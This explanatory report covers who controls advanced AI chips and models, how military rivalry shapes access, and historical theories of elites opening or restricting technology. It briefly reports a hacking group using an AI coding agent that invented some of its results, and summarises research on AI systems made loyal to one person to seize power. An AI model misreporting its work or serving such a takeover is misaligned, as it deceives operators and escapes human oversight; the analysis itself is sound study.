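# Military competition and control of access to advanced AI compute and models

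## What is access to advanced AI, and how concentrated is it?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres to build and run AI models. The United States and China have most of these chips, and firms in those countries have developed nearly all of the most capable models. Governments treat chips and models as sources of military and economic strength, and the United States has used its position to decide who abroad may have them.

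Whether military rivalry of this kind widens or narrows access to advanced AI may differ for four groups. Rival states want chips and models that their opponents would rather deny them. Allied and smaller states mostly buy or rent from American suppliers and want assurance that the supply will last. Armed forces want the best systems on terms that suit them. A country's own firms and public want to buy, study and build on AI without needing a government's permission.

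A single policy can help one of these groups and hurt another. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the United States keep the training of the most capable models at home and among its closest allies. Partner countries such as India and Brazil would get computing power somewhat below that level, and China would get none that confers a military advantage. This plan would increase India's access and reduce China's.

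Restrictions can also affect people they were not meant to cover. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Because computing capacity is scarce, one group's access also affects another's. A ban that keeps a chip out of China may let an American buyer get it sooner, and civilian firms cannot rent a data centre that a defence ministry has reserved.

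### From chip to service

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. In training, a cluster (many chips working as one system) processes vast amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model (called inference or deployment), including many copies at once. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

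Some forms of access to advanced AI compute and models are much easier to take away than others. A state that owns chips keeps them even if the supplier refuses to sell it more. A firm with remote access rents the use of chips in another company's data centre, and loses it when the contract ends or a regulator blocks it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies, though users still need chips to run them. Most people have hosted access, which means they send requests to a model on servers run by its developer or a cloud company, and the provider can monitor or end their use. In a gated release, only users approved by the developer or a government get hosted access.

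An access limit is any rule, price or practice that keeps a group from compute or a model it would otherwise use. One kind is an export control, a legal requirement to get a licence before sending goods, software or technology to certain countries or persons.

The chain behind a hosted model starts with chip design. Nvidia, a Californian company, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Nvidia can refuse a customer, and the US government can forbid a sale. Nvidia relies on other companies to make its chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* also lists TSMC as the producer of the advanced packaging that joins processors and high-bandwidth memory into one unit.

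Chip factories depend on suppliers of their own. According to Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026), the Dutch firm ASML supplies almost all of the world's lithography machines, which print microscopic circuits onto silicon. The machines contain critical American components, and the United States has used that dependence to press the Netherlands into refusing export licences for China. China has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity to refine rare earths, minerals used in semiconductors and other electronics. This gives it a chokepoint at the bottom of the supply chain, meaning a stage that so few actors control that they can cut others off.

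The United States, Europe, Taiwan and China can each withhold supplies from others, but their leverage is unequal. Späth points out that the United States can restrict ASML only through the Netherlands, whereas China can withhold rare earths on its own. In chips, China is in the weaker position. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts China's exposure to shocks in semiconductor supply at 2.7 times that of the United States. It also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028.

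Once chips have been made, most refusals of access are by one company to another. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The supplier may also be a competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay Elon Musk's xAI, a rival developer, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of its successor.

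*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control chips more firmly than data, algorithms or trained models. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, officials can count them, and large clusters are hard to hide. The other three are intangible, and one person's use of a copy doesn't limit another's. Anthropic's withdrawal of June 2026 qualifies this argument for models, because a developer that keeps the weights on servers under its control can end everyone's use within days. Control becomes difficult once others have copies of the weights.

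### What armed forces expect from advanced AI

Militaries already use AI to analyze intelligence. The software sifts satellite images, drone footage, sensor readings and social media posts and merges them into one picture of the battlefield, which Späth says would take human analysts days. Planners then build on that picture. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines Palantir's data software with Anthropic's Claude model, and in February 2026 it helped American planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In an earlier test, 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. These figures measure speed and volume, not how many of the targets were well chosen.

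Logistics is a less conspicuous military use of AI. A US Army system analyses maintenance records, usage patterns and environmental conditions to forecast which equipment will fail, so that commanders can send spare parts in advance.

The newest models seem to matter most in cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and harvesting passwords. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the agent invented some of its results, so the operators had to check them by hand. Models have become more capable since. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators published a test on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert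 about twenty hours to get through. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. The evaluators had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same performance.

These uses need a great deal of compute. Maven's use in the Iran campaign peaked at roughly 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments a language model processes), which Späth equates with some 80,000 heavy civilian users. The Pentagon's chief AI officer has compared compute to fuel that his forces must never run out of. Other military applications need far less. Ukrainian drones can lock onto a moving target with a small on-board computer, and Sastry and colleagues caution that a policy that monitors only large clusters would not cover such specialised military systems. The case for controlling large data centres rests much more on intelligence,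 planning and cyber operations than on drones.

### Where the computing power is

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control roughly nine-tenths of the compute behind frontier models. They cite CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects, which places 90 per cent of that computing power "in" the United States and China. CNAS cites a June 2025 page from Epoch AI, which gives 74.5 per cent for the United States and 14.1 per cent for China, a total of 88.6 per cent.

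Epoch added up the performance of 417 clusters by the country where they were located, not by who owned them or whose law governed them, so its totals do not establish which country controls the compute. The sample covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, including less than 4 per cent of Google's own chips and about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Epoch warned that a country's true share could easily differ from its estimate by five percentage points or more. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

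A newer estimate, made by Epoch AI in October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production data to track where AI chips have gone. It found that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. The earlier estimate used a different method, based on a sample of clusters that was not representative, so the fall in the two countries' combined share from 88.6 to 82 per cent is not evidence that the rest of the world has caught up.

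AI compute appears to be growing more concentrated in the United States. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts the US share of new AI compute at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Recent years account for much of the total because, according to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

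Smuggling is the largest known gap in the Chinese figures. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China, so an estimate that left these chips out would have to rise by about half to include them. The American lead would still be several times larger than that increase.

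China's share of the world's AI compute also depends on how it is measured. China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* calculates from Epoch's ownership data that China's share is around 11 per cent when measured by the electricity the chips draw.

H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak rate of simple 8-bit calculations, which is a poor guide to how many AI agents the chip can serve at once, because that also depends on memory and the links between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's work, the world's peak capacity grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its estimated capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips made up half of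 the peak capacity but 73 per cent of the capacity for agents. A country with few Blackwell chips is therefore further behind in running models than its share of peak capacity suggests. However, the figures for agent capacity are calculated, and when Epoch checked the calculation on one model, the newest Blackwell system delivered about half of the predicted throughput.

### Who owns it, and who uses it

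Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. These chips are a different set from the 72 per cent of compute that went to the United States, because the five companies also build data centres abroad and other firms own chips in the United States.

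Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset, the source of the 71 per cent figure, assigns each chip to a company without strict legal criteria, and some data centres have several co-owners. It excludes smuggled chips and does not record where chips are located. It also does not show who uses them. For example, chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates AI chip use by five leading developers in December 2025. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is now part of Musk's company SpaceX.

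| Developer | Compute in use, H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Own data centres |

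The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Customers had bought roughly 20 million by then, but chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were operating if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. The five developers therefore used about two-fifths to half of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other workloads.

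The use of AI compute is less concentrated than its ownership, but that may soon change. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. In a case that Epoch offers as an illustration rather than a forecast, the two companies start with 20 per cent of the total and keep growing a third faster than it does. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Their demand has already tightened the market, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent in 2026 when Epoch wrote in May. Price rises like this limit access for universities and small firms, just as licence rules do.

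The largest single site is Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. The size of a site affects who can train the largest models, because training on one large cluster avoids the losses that come with moving data between distant sites. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but such counts are less useful because they give a small server hall the same weight as Colossus 2.

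Spending plans give some idea of the next few years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of US economic output, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. A later Goldman Sachs projection, reported on a financial news site by Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*, puts spending by the five large American cloud and internet companies at roughly $764 billion and by China's four major players (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance) at about $102 billion. These totals are grouped by where companies have their headquarters, so an American data centre in Europe counts as American. They also include investment in things other than chips, and money spent in China on chips that Nvidia may not sell there buys less computing power than the same amount spent in the United States.

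### Who can cut it off

Ownership and location do not capture legal control, a government's power to permit or forbid use. All three can be split between countries, as with a campus planned in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 is to build it, and American companies will help to operate it. Egan describes an agreement under which the United States would enable the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, so the campus can grow only as fast as Washington allows. A map of data centres would count the finished campus as Emirati compute despite this US control over its chip supply.

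Most national AI programmes have the same dependence. Of the 185 government-backed projects that CNAS tracks outside the usual commercial market, more than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026, but a project can depend on foreign suppliers without disclosing them. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any such compute project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

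Legal control over a model depends more on the developer's home country than on where the servers are. Poleg shows from Epoch's database that developers in the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models. The June 2026 directive applied to foreign users wherever they were, and businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access to the models overnight with no contractual remedy. American legal reach is therefore wider than the country's 72 per cent share of the world's chips suggests, because it covers Nvidia hardware in Abu Dhabi and hosted models that a British ministry uses from London. Chinese firms can rent computing power outside China, and neither the ownership data nor the customs records will list it as theirs.

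If a government builds its own data centre to escape this dependence, no foreign cloud company can lock it out of its files or stop it from running an open-weight model. But as CNAS observes, the government now depends on the chip supplier instead of the cloud provider, and it will need that supplier again when the chips are due for replacement.

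## When does military rivalry lead elites to open access at home?

A government that fears a rival abroad has a reason to let its firms and citizens use any technology that makes the country stronger. It also has a reason to keep that technology among people it trusts, because those who gain wealth or weapons from it may later use them against the government. Research on how rulers handle this trade-off draws mostly on the railways, factories and armies of the last four centuries. Much of it concerns access in a broader sense, including who may found a company, a bank or a political party.

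### How restricted entry keeps the peace

*Violence and Social Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2009) begins with a society in which several leaders command armed followers. None of them can safely disarm first. Peace can still hold if each leader controls land, labour or trade that yields more in peacetime. The extra income is a rent, a return above what an asset would earn in its best alternative use. Since war would destroy the rents, each leader can believe that the others also prefer peace.

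The rents last only while entry is limited. If anyone could open a bank or a trading company, competition would drive down profits and the leaders would have less to lose from a war. The ruling coalition therefore lets only its members engage in valuable activities or form organisations that the state will recognise and support. North and Wallis call this a limited access order. In an open access order, anyone who meets impersonal rules may form political and economic organisations. By their count, about 25 countries with 15 per cent of the world's population had open access orders when they wrote.

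Open access orders instead control violence by making the army and police answer to the political system, where a government needs broad support from economic and social groups to stay in office. New firms and parties keep forming without the government's permission, so it cannot secure everyone's loyalty with privileges. This makes opening risky for a limited access order, because a ruler who lets competitors in before the armed factions are under control removes the income that was keeping those factions from fighting.

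Three "doorstep conditions" make the change possible. The law must bind members of the elite in their dealings with one another. Organisations, including the state, must outlive the people who run them. Political authorities must have consolidated control of the military. A closed society can meet all three conditions and stay closed. But once it meets them, members of the elite may find a right they all hold safer than a personal privilege that depends on favour, and they sometimes gain by extending such rights to others.

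North and Wallis regard control of the military as the hardest condition to achieve. If one organisation holds all the weapons, no other armed force can discipline it, so civilian organisations must use other means, mainly money. In the European cases, a separate body such as a parliament decided when to fight and how much to spend, while commanders decided how to fight. Many countries with civilian governments would not meet this condition. A country fails if its officers serve in the legislature, or if its armed forces choose their own leaders or own large businesses that they can sell without civilian consent.

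### War alone did not open societies

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war built the modern European state. Armies became larger and more expensive, and rulers who needed money had to make concessions to merchants and bankers. North and Wallis accept most of Tilly's facts but doubt that military competition was a sufficient cause. Europe's rulers had been fighting one another since before the Roman Empire, and a bigger army had always been useful. Yet consolidated political control of the military appeared only after 1700 and in only a few countries.

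Their counter-examples are Spain and Russia, which both faced intense military pressure but did not develop economic organisations independent of the court. Spain had an enormous army and navy and managed its war debts responsibly until the 1580s, but it raised the money through personal connections at court. Russia's rulers lacked cash and paid for their army with grants of land.

In 1665 the British navy's food supply depended on the personal credit of one official, Denis Gauden, to whom the government owed almost £426,000. Potential suppliers could not know whom Gauden would pay first, so few competed. In the eighteenth century the navy began paying contractors in bills that they could sell for cash on a financial market, and it divided its contracts among several large firms. Costs fell and the food improved. Around 1700 no navy could keep a large fleet at sea for much more than a month,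 but during the Seven Years' War a British fleet stayed off the French coast for six months.

War gave the navy a strong motive to find better suppliers. It could do so because Parliament now guaranteed the public debt and investors could punish late payment by charging more interest. Only a handful of big firms gained access to naval contracts.

### Why rulers block useful technology

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that a ruler may refuse a technology that raises output, and therefore tax revenue, because it could make the ruler easier to remove. The paper calls this the political replacement effect. New technology can enrich a rival group or cause unrest in places where the army is not prepared for it. Fear of lost profits does not fully explain the refusal, since a group that kept its power could tax the winners and compensate itself.

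In their model, the ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α, and citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. The ruler's advantage over challengers is μ if the technology is adopted and γμ if it is not, where γ measures how much adoption erodes the advantage. The ruler adopts when

α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

The bracket on the left is the chance of keeping power after adoption, and the right-hand side is the chance after refusal. Both are limited to values between 0 and 1.

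Suppose the technology raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and γ is 2. A ruler with no advantage over challengers (μ = 0) keeps power with probability 0.5 after adopting and 0.4 after refusing, and so adopts. A fully secure ruler (μ = 0.5) keeps power either way and adopts for the revenue. A ruler with μ = 0.2 keeps power with probability 0.7 after adopting and 0.8 after refusing. The extra revenue raises the value of adopting only to 0.77, which is still below 0.8, so this ruler blocks the technology. Blocking therefore comes from rulers with a moderate advantage, who are likely to keep power without the technology but more likely to lose it if they adopt.

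Rulers are more likely to block new industry when they collect large rents from an older source, such as land, because they would lose more if they lost office. They are less likely to block it when the workforce is educated, because skills raise the return on new industry.

A foreign threat adds the chance that an invader will remove the ruler, and better technology lowers that chance. If the threat is serious enough, the ruler in the middle case switches to adoption, which is then worth 0.85 in relative terms against 0.80 for not adopting. The formula implies that a threat can multiply the relative value of adopting by at most α. So if a technology adds little to national strength, even a grave threat will not persuade a ruler who fears replacement to adopt it.

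In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the ruler's revenue rises with adoption. But opening an economy to competitors may also reduce the elite's rents, as North and Wallis emphasise. An example with invented numbers combines the two ideas. The elite earns rents of 10 if it keeps access closed and 7 if it opens access, and its expected rents are these amounts multiplied by the regime's chance of survival.

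| Situation | Expected rents if closed | Expected rents if open |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign threat | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.97 × 7 = 6.8 |
| Serious foreign threat | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 | 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 |
| Serious threat, and a 10% risk that opening costs the elite its power | 5.0 | 0.9 × 5.6 = 5.04 |

Under the threat, opening access is worthwhile because doing so raises the regime's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8. A 10 per cent risk of losing power at home removes nearly all of that gain, and at about 11 per cent the elite would rather keep access closed. Opening might make everyone in the country safer, but the elite can still reject it because it values only the outcomes in which it keeps power.

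The historical cases fit the model reasonably well. Under Nikolai I, who ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855, the state feared that railways and factories would bring revolutionary workers together, and the country built only one railway line. Defeat in the Crimean War led his successor to build railways and free the serfs. Industry grew quickly and, as the state had feared, social turbulence in the cities culminated in the revolution of 1905.

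Japan's leaders began to industrialise after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. They left much of the new industry to a few wealthy families close to the government. They also adopted a constitution that reserved the upper house largely for the ruling elite and gave the military sweeping powers. Foreign pressure opened Japan to new technology while political power became more centralised.

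Acemoglu and Robinson rightly call these readings speculative. They use histories whose outcomes they already know to infer how secure each elite felt. They also suggest that the Crimean defeat weakened the Russian monarchy at home, and in their model such weakness can encourage adoption even without a foreign threat. The Russian case therefore cannot show whether the foreign threat or the monarchy's weakness at home changed the policy.

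### Soldiers and votes

Rivalry can lead more directly to political inclusion when states rely on mass armies. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) models a rich minority that needs poorer citizens to fight for it. A government can conscript men, but it cannot easily make them fight hard, so it has to offer a reward. Soldiers have reason to doubt a promise to share income after the war, because the elite will be tempted to break it once a long peace arrives. The vote is a more credible reward, since citizens who hold power can set taxes themselves. In the model, the elite promises democracy during a war and grants it soon afterwards, because another war still seems likely and cheated soldiers would not fight hard in it.

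How much the elite concedes depends on how much it would lose in a defeat. If it would lose little, it offers nothing. If defeat would be ruinous, citizens believe even a promise of money, because the elite could not risk having soldiers who no longer trusted it, and so it can keep the vote to itself. Democracy emerges when the threat is between these two levels, provided that fighting is burdensome enough for citizens to demand a large reward.

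Prussia is the main example of a severe threat. After Napoleon defeated its army in 1806, the government abolished serfdom and introduced general military service. After unification, Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883, then accident insurance and pensions, and by the end of the century it had the most comprehensive social insurance in the world. Rivalry had given ordinary Germans a share of the income but not much say over policy, because a weighted voting system in Prussia kept power with landowners and industrialists.

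*The Martial Origins of Democracy*, by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, describes a similar exchange from the citizens' side, in which conscription works like a tax in the form of labour and people regard it as legitimate only if they can vote.

Ticchi and Vindigni support their argument with national histories and the dates of voting reforms. Austria introduced universal suffrage in 1918, Germany in 1919, and France and Italy in 1946. But their list also includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which stayed neutral in the First World War and made the change during or just after it. Fear of revolution is a competing explanation, which Acemoglu and Robinson have developed in other work, and Germany and Austria both had revolutions in 1918. We cannot tell from the timing of the reforms which motive mattered more.

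The statistical evidence is better on why mass armies appeared at all. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2012) uses data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, covering 443 country-years of war. It compares each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences such as geography. Army size and the share of the population under arms did not rise significantly with the French Revolution, although many scholars credit it with inventing the nation in arms. After 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in war, armies were larger by about two million men on average, and the share under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6 per cent.

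Railways made such armies possible by carrying food and munitions to millions of men, who would otherwise have starved after eating what the surrounding land could provide. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. To check that governments had not built railways because they expected a big war, Onorato and colleagues predicted each great power's network from the railways of smaller neighbours, and the main result held.

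From 1970 the share of people under arms fell by about two percentage points, to roughly its level before railways. The paper's explanation is that missiles and precision weapons let states use force from a distance with fewer soldiers. Soviet planners feared this shift in the late 1970s because their war plan depended on pushing a mass army westwards. This part of the evidence is weaker because great powers fought few wars after 1970, and because measures of nuclear weapons gave similar results to the measure of cruise missiles. The data therefore do not show which technology ended the mass army.

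Onorato and colleagues measured soldiers, not voting rights, but their dates matter for Ticchi and Vindigni's theory, which they apply only to mass armies. If mass armies lasted little more than a century, great powers have had a much weaker military reason to include their citizens since about 1970. The established democracies among them did not take the vote away. Ticchi and Vindigni's model allows for this, because citizens who have gained power keep it. North and Wallis would point to the many firms, parties and associations that can resist a government in an open access order. But governments also still needed people as workers and taxpayers, so the end of mass armies only partly tests what happens when governments no longer need their citizens.

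### Would AI strengthen or weaken the bargain?

The case that rivalry will widen domestic access to AI rests on the value of broad adoption. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines how past industrial revolutions changed the ranking of leading economies. Ding argues that the most important technologies have many uses and pay off slowly, as they spread through the whole economy. The advantage then goes to the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to adapt them, rather than, as is commonly thought, to the one that dominates the newest industries and collects the profits.

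In his account, the United States overtook its rivals around the turn of the twentieth century because machine tools and mechanical engineering skills spread widely there, even though Germany led in chemicals. Japan later excelled in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry, but the United States adopted computers across more of its economy and kept its lead. If AI follows this pattern, a government that reserves the best models for its armed forces and a few contractors will weaken itself over time. Universities, small firms and local engineers would need chips and models too.

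Ding's evidence comes from a small number of cases and concerns economic leadership over decades, so it gives leaders who expect the decisive confrontation within a few years less reason to open access. Broad adoption also may not require much political openness. Meiji Japan spread industrial technology through firms close to the state, and a modern government could license AI to thousands of approved companies while denying the public any means to study, modify or independently run the models.

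The opposing argument is that AI could remove the need for citizens' cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service. Elections and laws help, but they have worked alongside that dependence. As AI takes over citizens' work, governments and firms can neglect people with fewer consequences for themselves, and competition pushes them to replace people even if nobody intends to weaken the public. A government under military pressure would then want more AI and have less reason to share control over it.

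*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a long-standing obstacle to seizing power, which is that a leader needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders and some of them may refuse. AI systems that do their jobs could be made loyal to one person, and a small group with exclusive access to the strongest systems could use them to plan the takeover. North and Wallis's third doorstep condition, political control of the military, would then depend on who controls the software. A legislature that holds the military budget might still be unable to stop a force that needs few people to operate it.

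There are early signs that AI can reduce the number of people a military task requires. In the Maven test, twenty people did the work of 2,000, which would leave far fewer people to object to an order or report an abuse. But targeting is only one military task, and the same forces still need technicians, commanders and infantry. Rulers who depended less on soldiers might also depend more on AI engineers and chip suppliers, who would have their own bargaining power.

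Acemoglu and Robinson's model of nineteenth-century political change suggests why the source of a government's income could matter as much as the number of its soldiers. Rulers have a stronger motive to hold on to power when their rents do not depend on a skilled population, as with rents from land, the model's main example. A few very large data centres might have a similar effect if they could produce much of a country's output with little labour. Their owners and the government that taxed them would then gain less from an educated public and have more to lose from competitors. The application to data centres is an inference from the model, which was built to explain an earlier period.

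Both Ding and Kulveit et al. could be right for a while, if AI spreads through every industry while workers lose bargaining power. Their predictions differ on whether adopting AI will continue to require people. If hospitals, factories and armies need many trained staff to make AI useful, a government in a long contest has to educate those people and give them access. If AI systems can adapt themselves to each workplace, the government can get the economic benefits without those people.

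Data on employment and training could help distinguish these cases. Ding's argument would gain support if, over a decade or more, countries with weaker models but wider adoption grew faster than countries with the best models but narrow adoption, and if the successful adopters kept hiring engineers. The argument from dependence would gain support if governments drew a rising share of revenue from a few AI companies and then cut public services or political rights, particularly where the armed forces had also automated much of their work. States funded by oil are only a partial comparison, because oil revenue frees a government from taxing its people but does not replace their labour in other industries or in the army.

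Changes in domestic access after a sudden increase in foreign threat would be more direct evidence. Researchers could compare the computing power and models available to universities and small firms before and after a crisis, and check whether new restrictions expired when the danger passed. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June 2026 is only weak evidence that rivalry makes a government close access at home, because Americans lost access only as a side effect.

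## When can suppliers keep a military technology from rivals?

Governments that open a technology to their own firms often try to deny it to other states, with mixed results. The United States cut Britain, its closest wartime partner, off from atomic secrets in 1946, and Britain tested its own bomb six years later. Western governments restricted computer exports for more than four decades, but they kept raising the limit on how powerful the computers could be. Political scientists explain such differences by who controls the supply, whether the suppliers want the same thing, and how easily others can recognise and copy the technology.

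### Power at the centre of a network

Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponised interdependence* that money, data and goods move through networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Businesses create these hubs for commercial reasons. A bank, for example, joins the messaging system that other banks already use, which makes the system more useful to the next bank. A government with legal authority over a hub can later use it against other states.

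The government can read the information that passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. The government can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A government gains little power from having a hub on its territory if it lacks the laws and agencies to direct the companies that run the hub. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages banks use to arrange international transfers. The United States and its European allies could together make SWIFT hand over data and disconnect banks, as happened to Iranian banks in 2012. American internet companies gave Washington a great deal of intelligence, but no US institution could order them to cut off other countries. Several administrations also believed an open internet served American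 interests better.

Some markets have no hub to control. Oil comes from so many sellers that a buyer who loses one can usually find another.

Farrell and Newman expect coercion to weaken the networks that make it possible. States stay in a network while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and each use of a chokepoint makes staying look more dangerous. In 2018 the United States barred the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from buying American components, and the Chinese government appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips in response. Farrell and Newman think American power would suffer more if allies left, because European states control important hubs themselves or could build replacements, as they have in satellite navigation.

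They do not predict how long exit takes, and it has been slow in chips. Eight years after the ZTE ban, Huawei still makes only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia.

### Competition and collusion among suppliers

A chokepoint weakens once a second supplier is willing to sell. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) applies this point to reactors, uranium and the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Countries sell these goods for civilian power programmes, but a buyer can use them to make a bomb. When several suppliers compete, the buyer can bargain for a lower price, a better product and looser conditions on its use. The buyer benefits even if it negotiates with only one supplier, because that supplier knows it has rivals.

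The great powers have reason to regulate the nuclear market, because each new nuclear state limits their freedom of action. Gheorghe expects them to regulate it best when one power dominates, less well when there are two, and worst when there are several. With two or more powers, intense rivalry makes cooperation harder. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when superpower rivalry was most intense, and two did between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, with the United States dominant, one state acquired them and another gave them up.

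These counts give the theory only modest support. The first seven nuclear states include the United States and the Soviet Union, which later became the regulators. Without them, a new nuclear state emerged every six years in the early period and every eight years in the late Cold War. The decline after 1991 is clearer, but it is based on only one new nuclear state in 24 years, and the reason may be that fewer governments wanted the bomb.

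Rivals can still cooperate to keep a technology from everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union did this through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Early proliferation had disrupted both alliances, with France pulling away from NATO and China from the Soviet Union. Neither superpower wanted to press its own clients to give up nuclear weapons while the other let its clients build them. By colluding, each could share the burden of enforcement and guard against being exploited by the other.

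Coercing every state that might want a bomb would have been too burdensome, so the superpowers also needed most states to comply voluntarily. The treaty offered these states access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would also go without nuclear weapons. The superpowers could then concentrate on the few states that refused. Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or obey the treaty.

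The historian Leopoldo Nuti proposes a different cause for the collusion in a collection of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both needed to stabilise Europe. The Soviet Union was especially worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany. If Nuti is right, collusion depended on a military balance in which neither side expected to win by helping its friends.

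Nuti also points out that broader strategy took priority over non-proliferation when the two conflicted. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, so it set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The same problem may be returning. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that growing rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that the non-proliferation regime relied on.

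### Can anyone tell what it is for?

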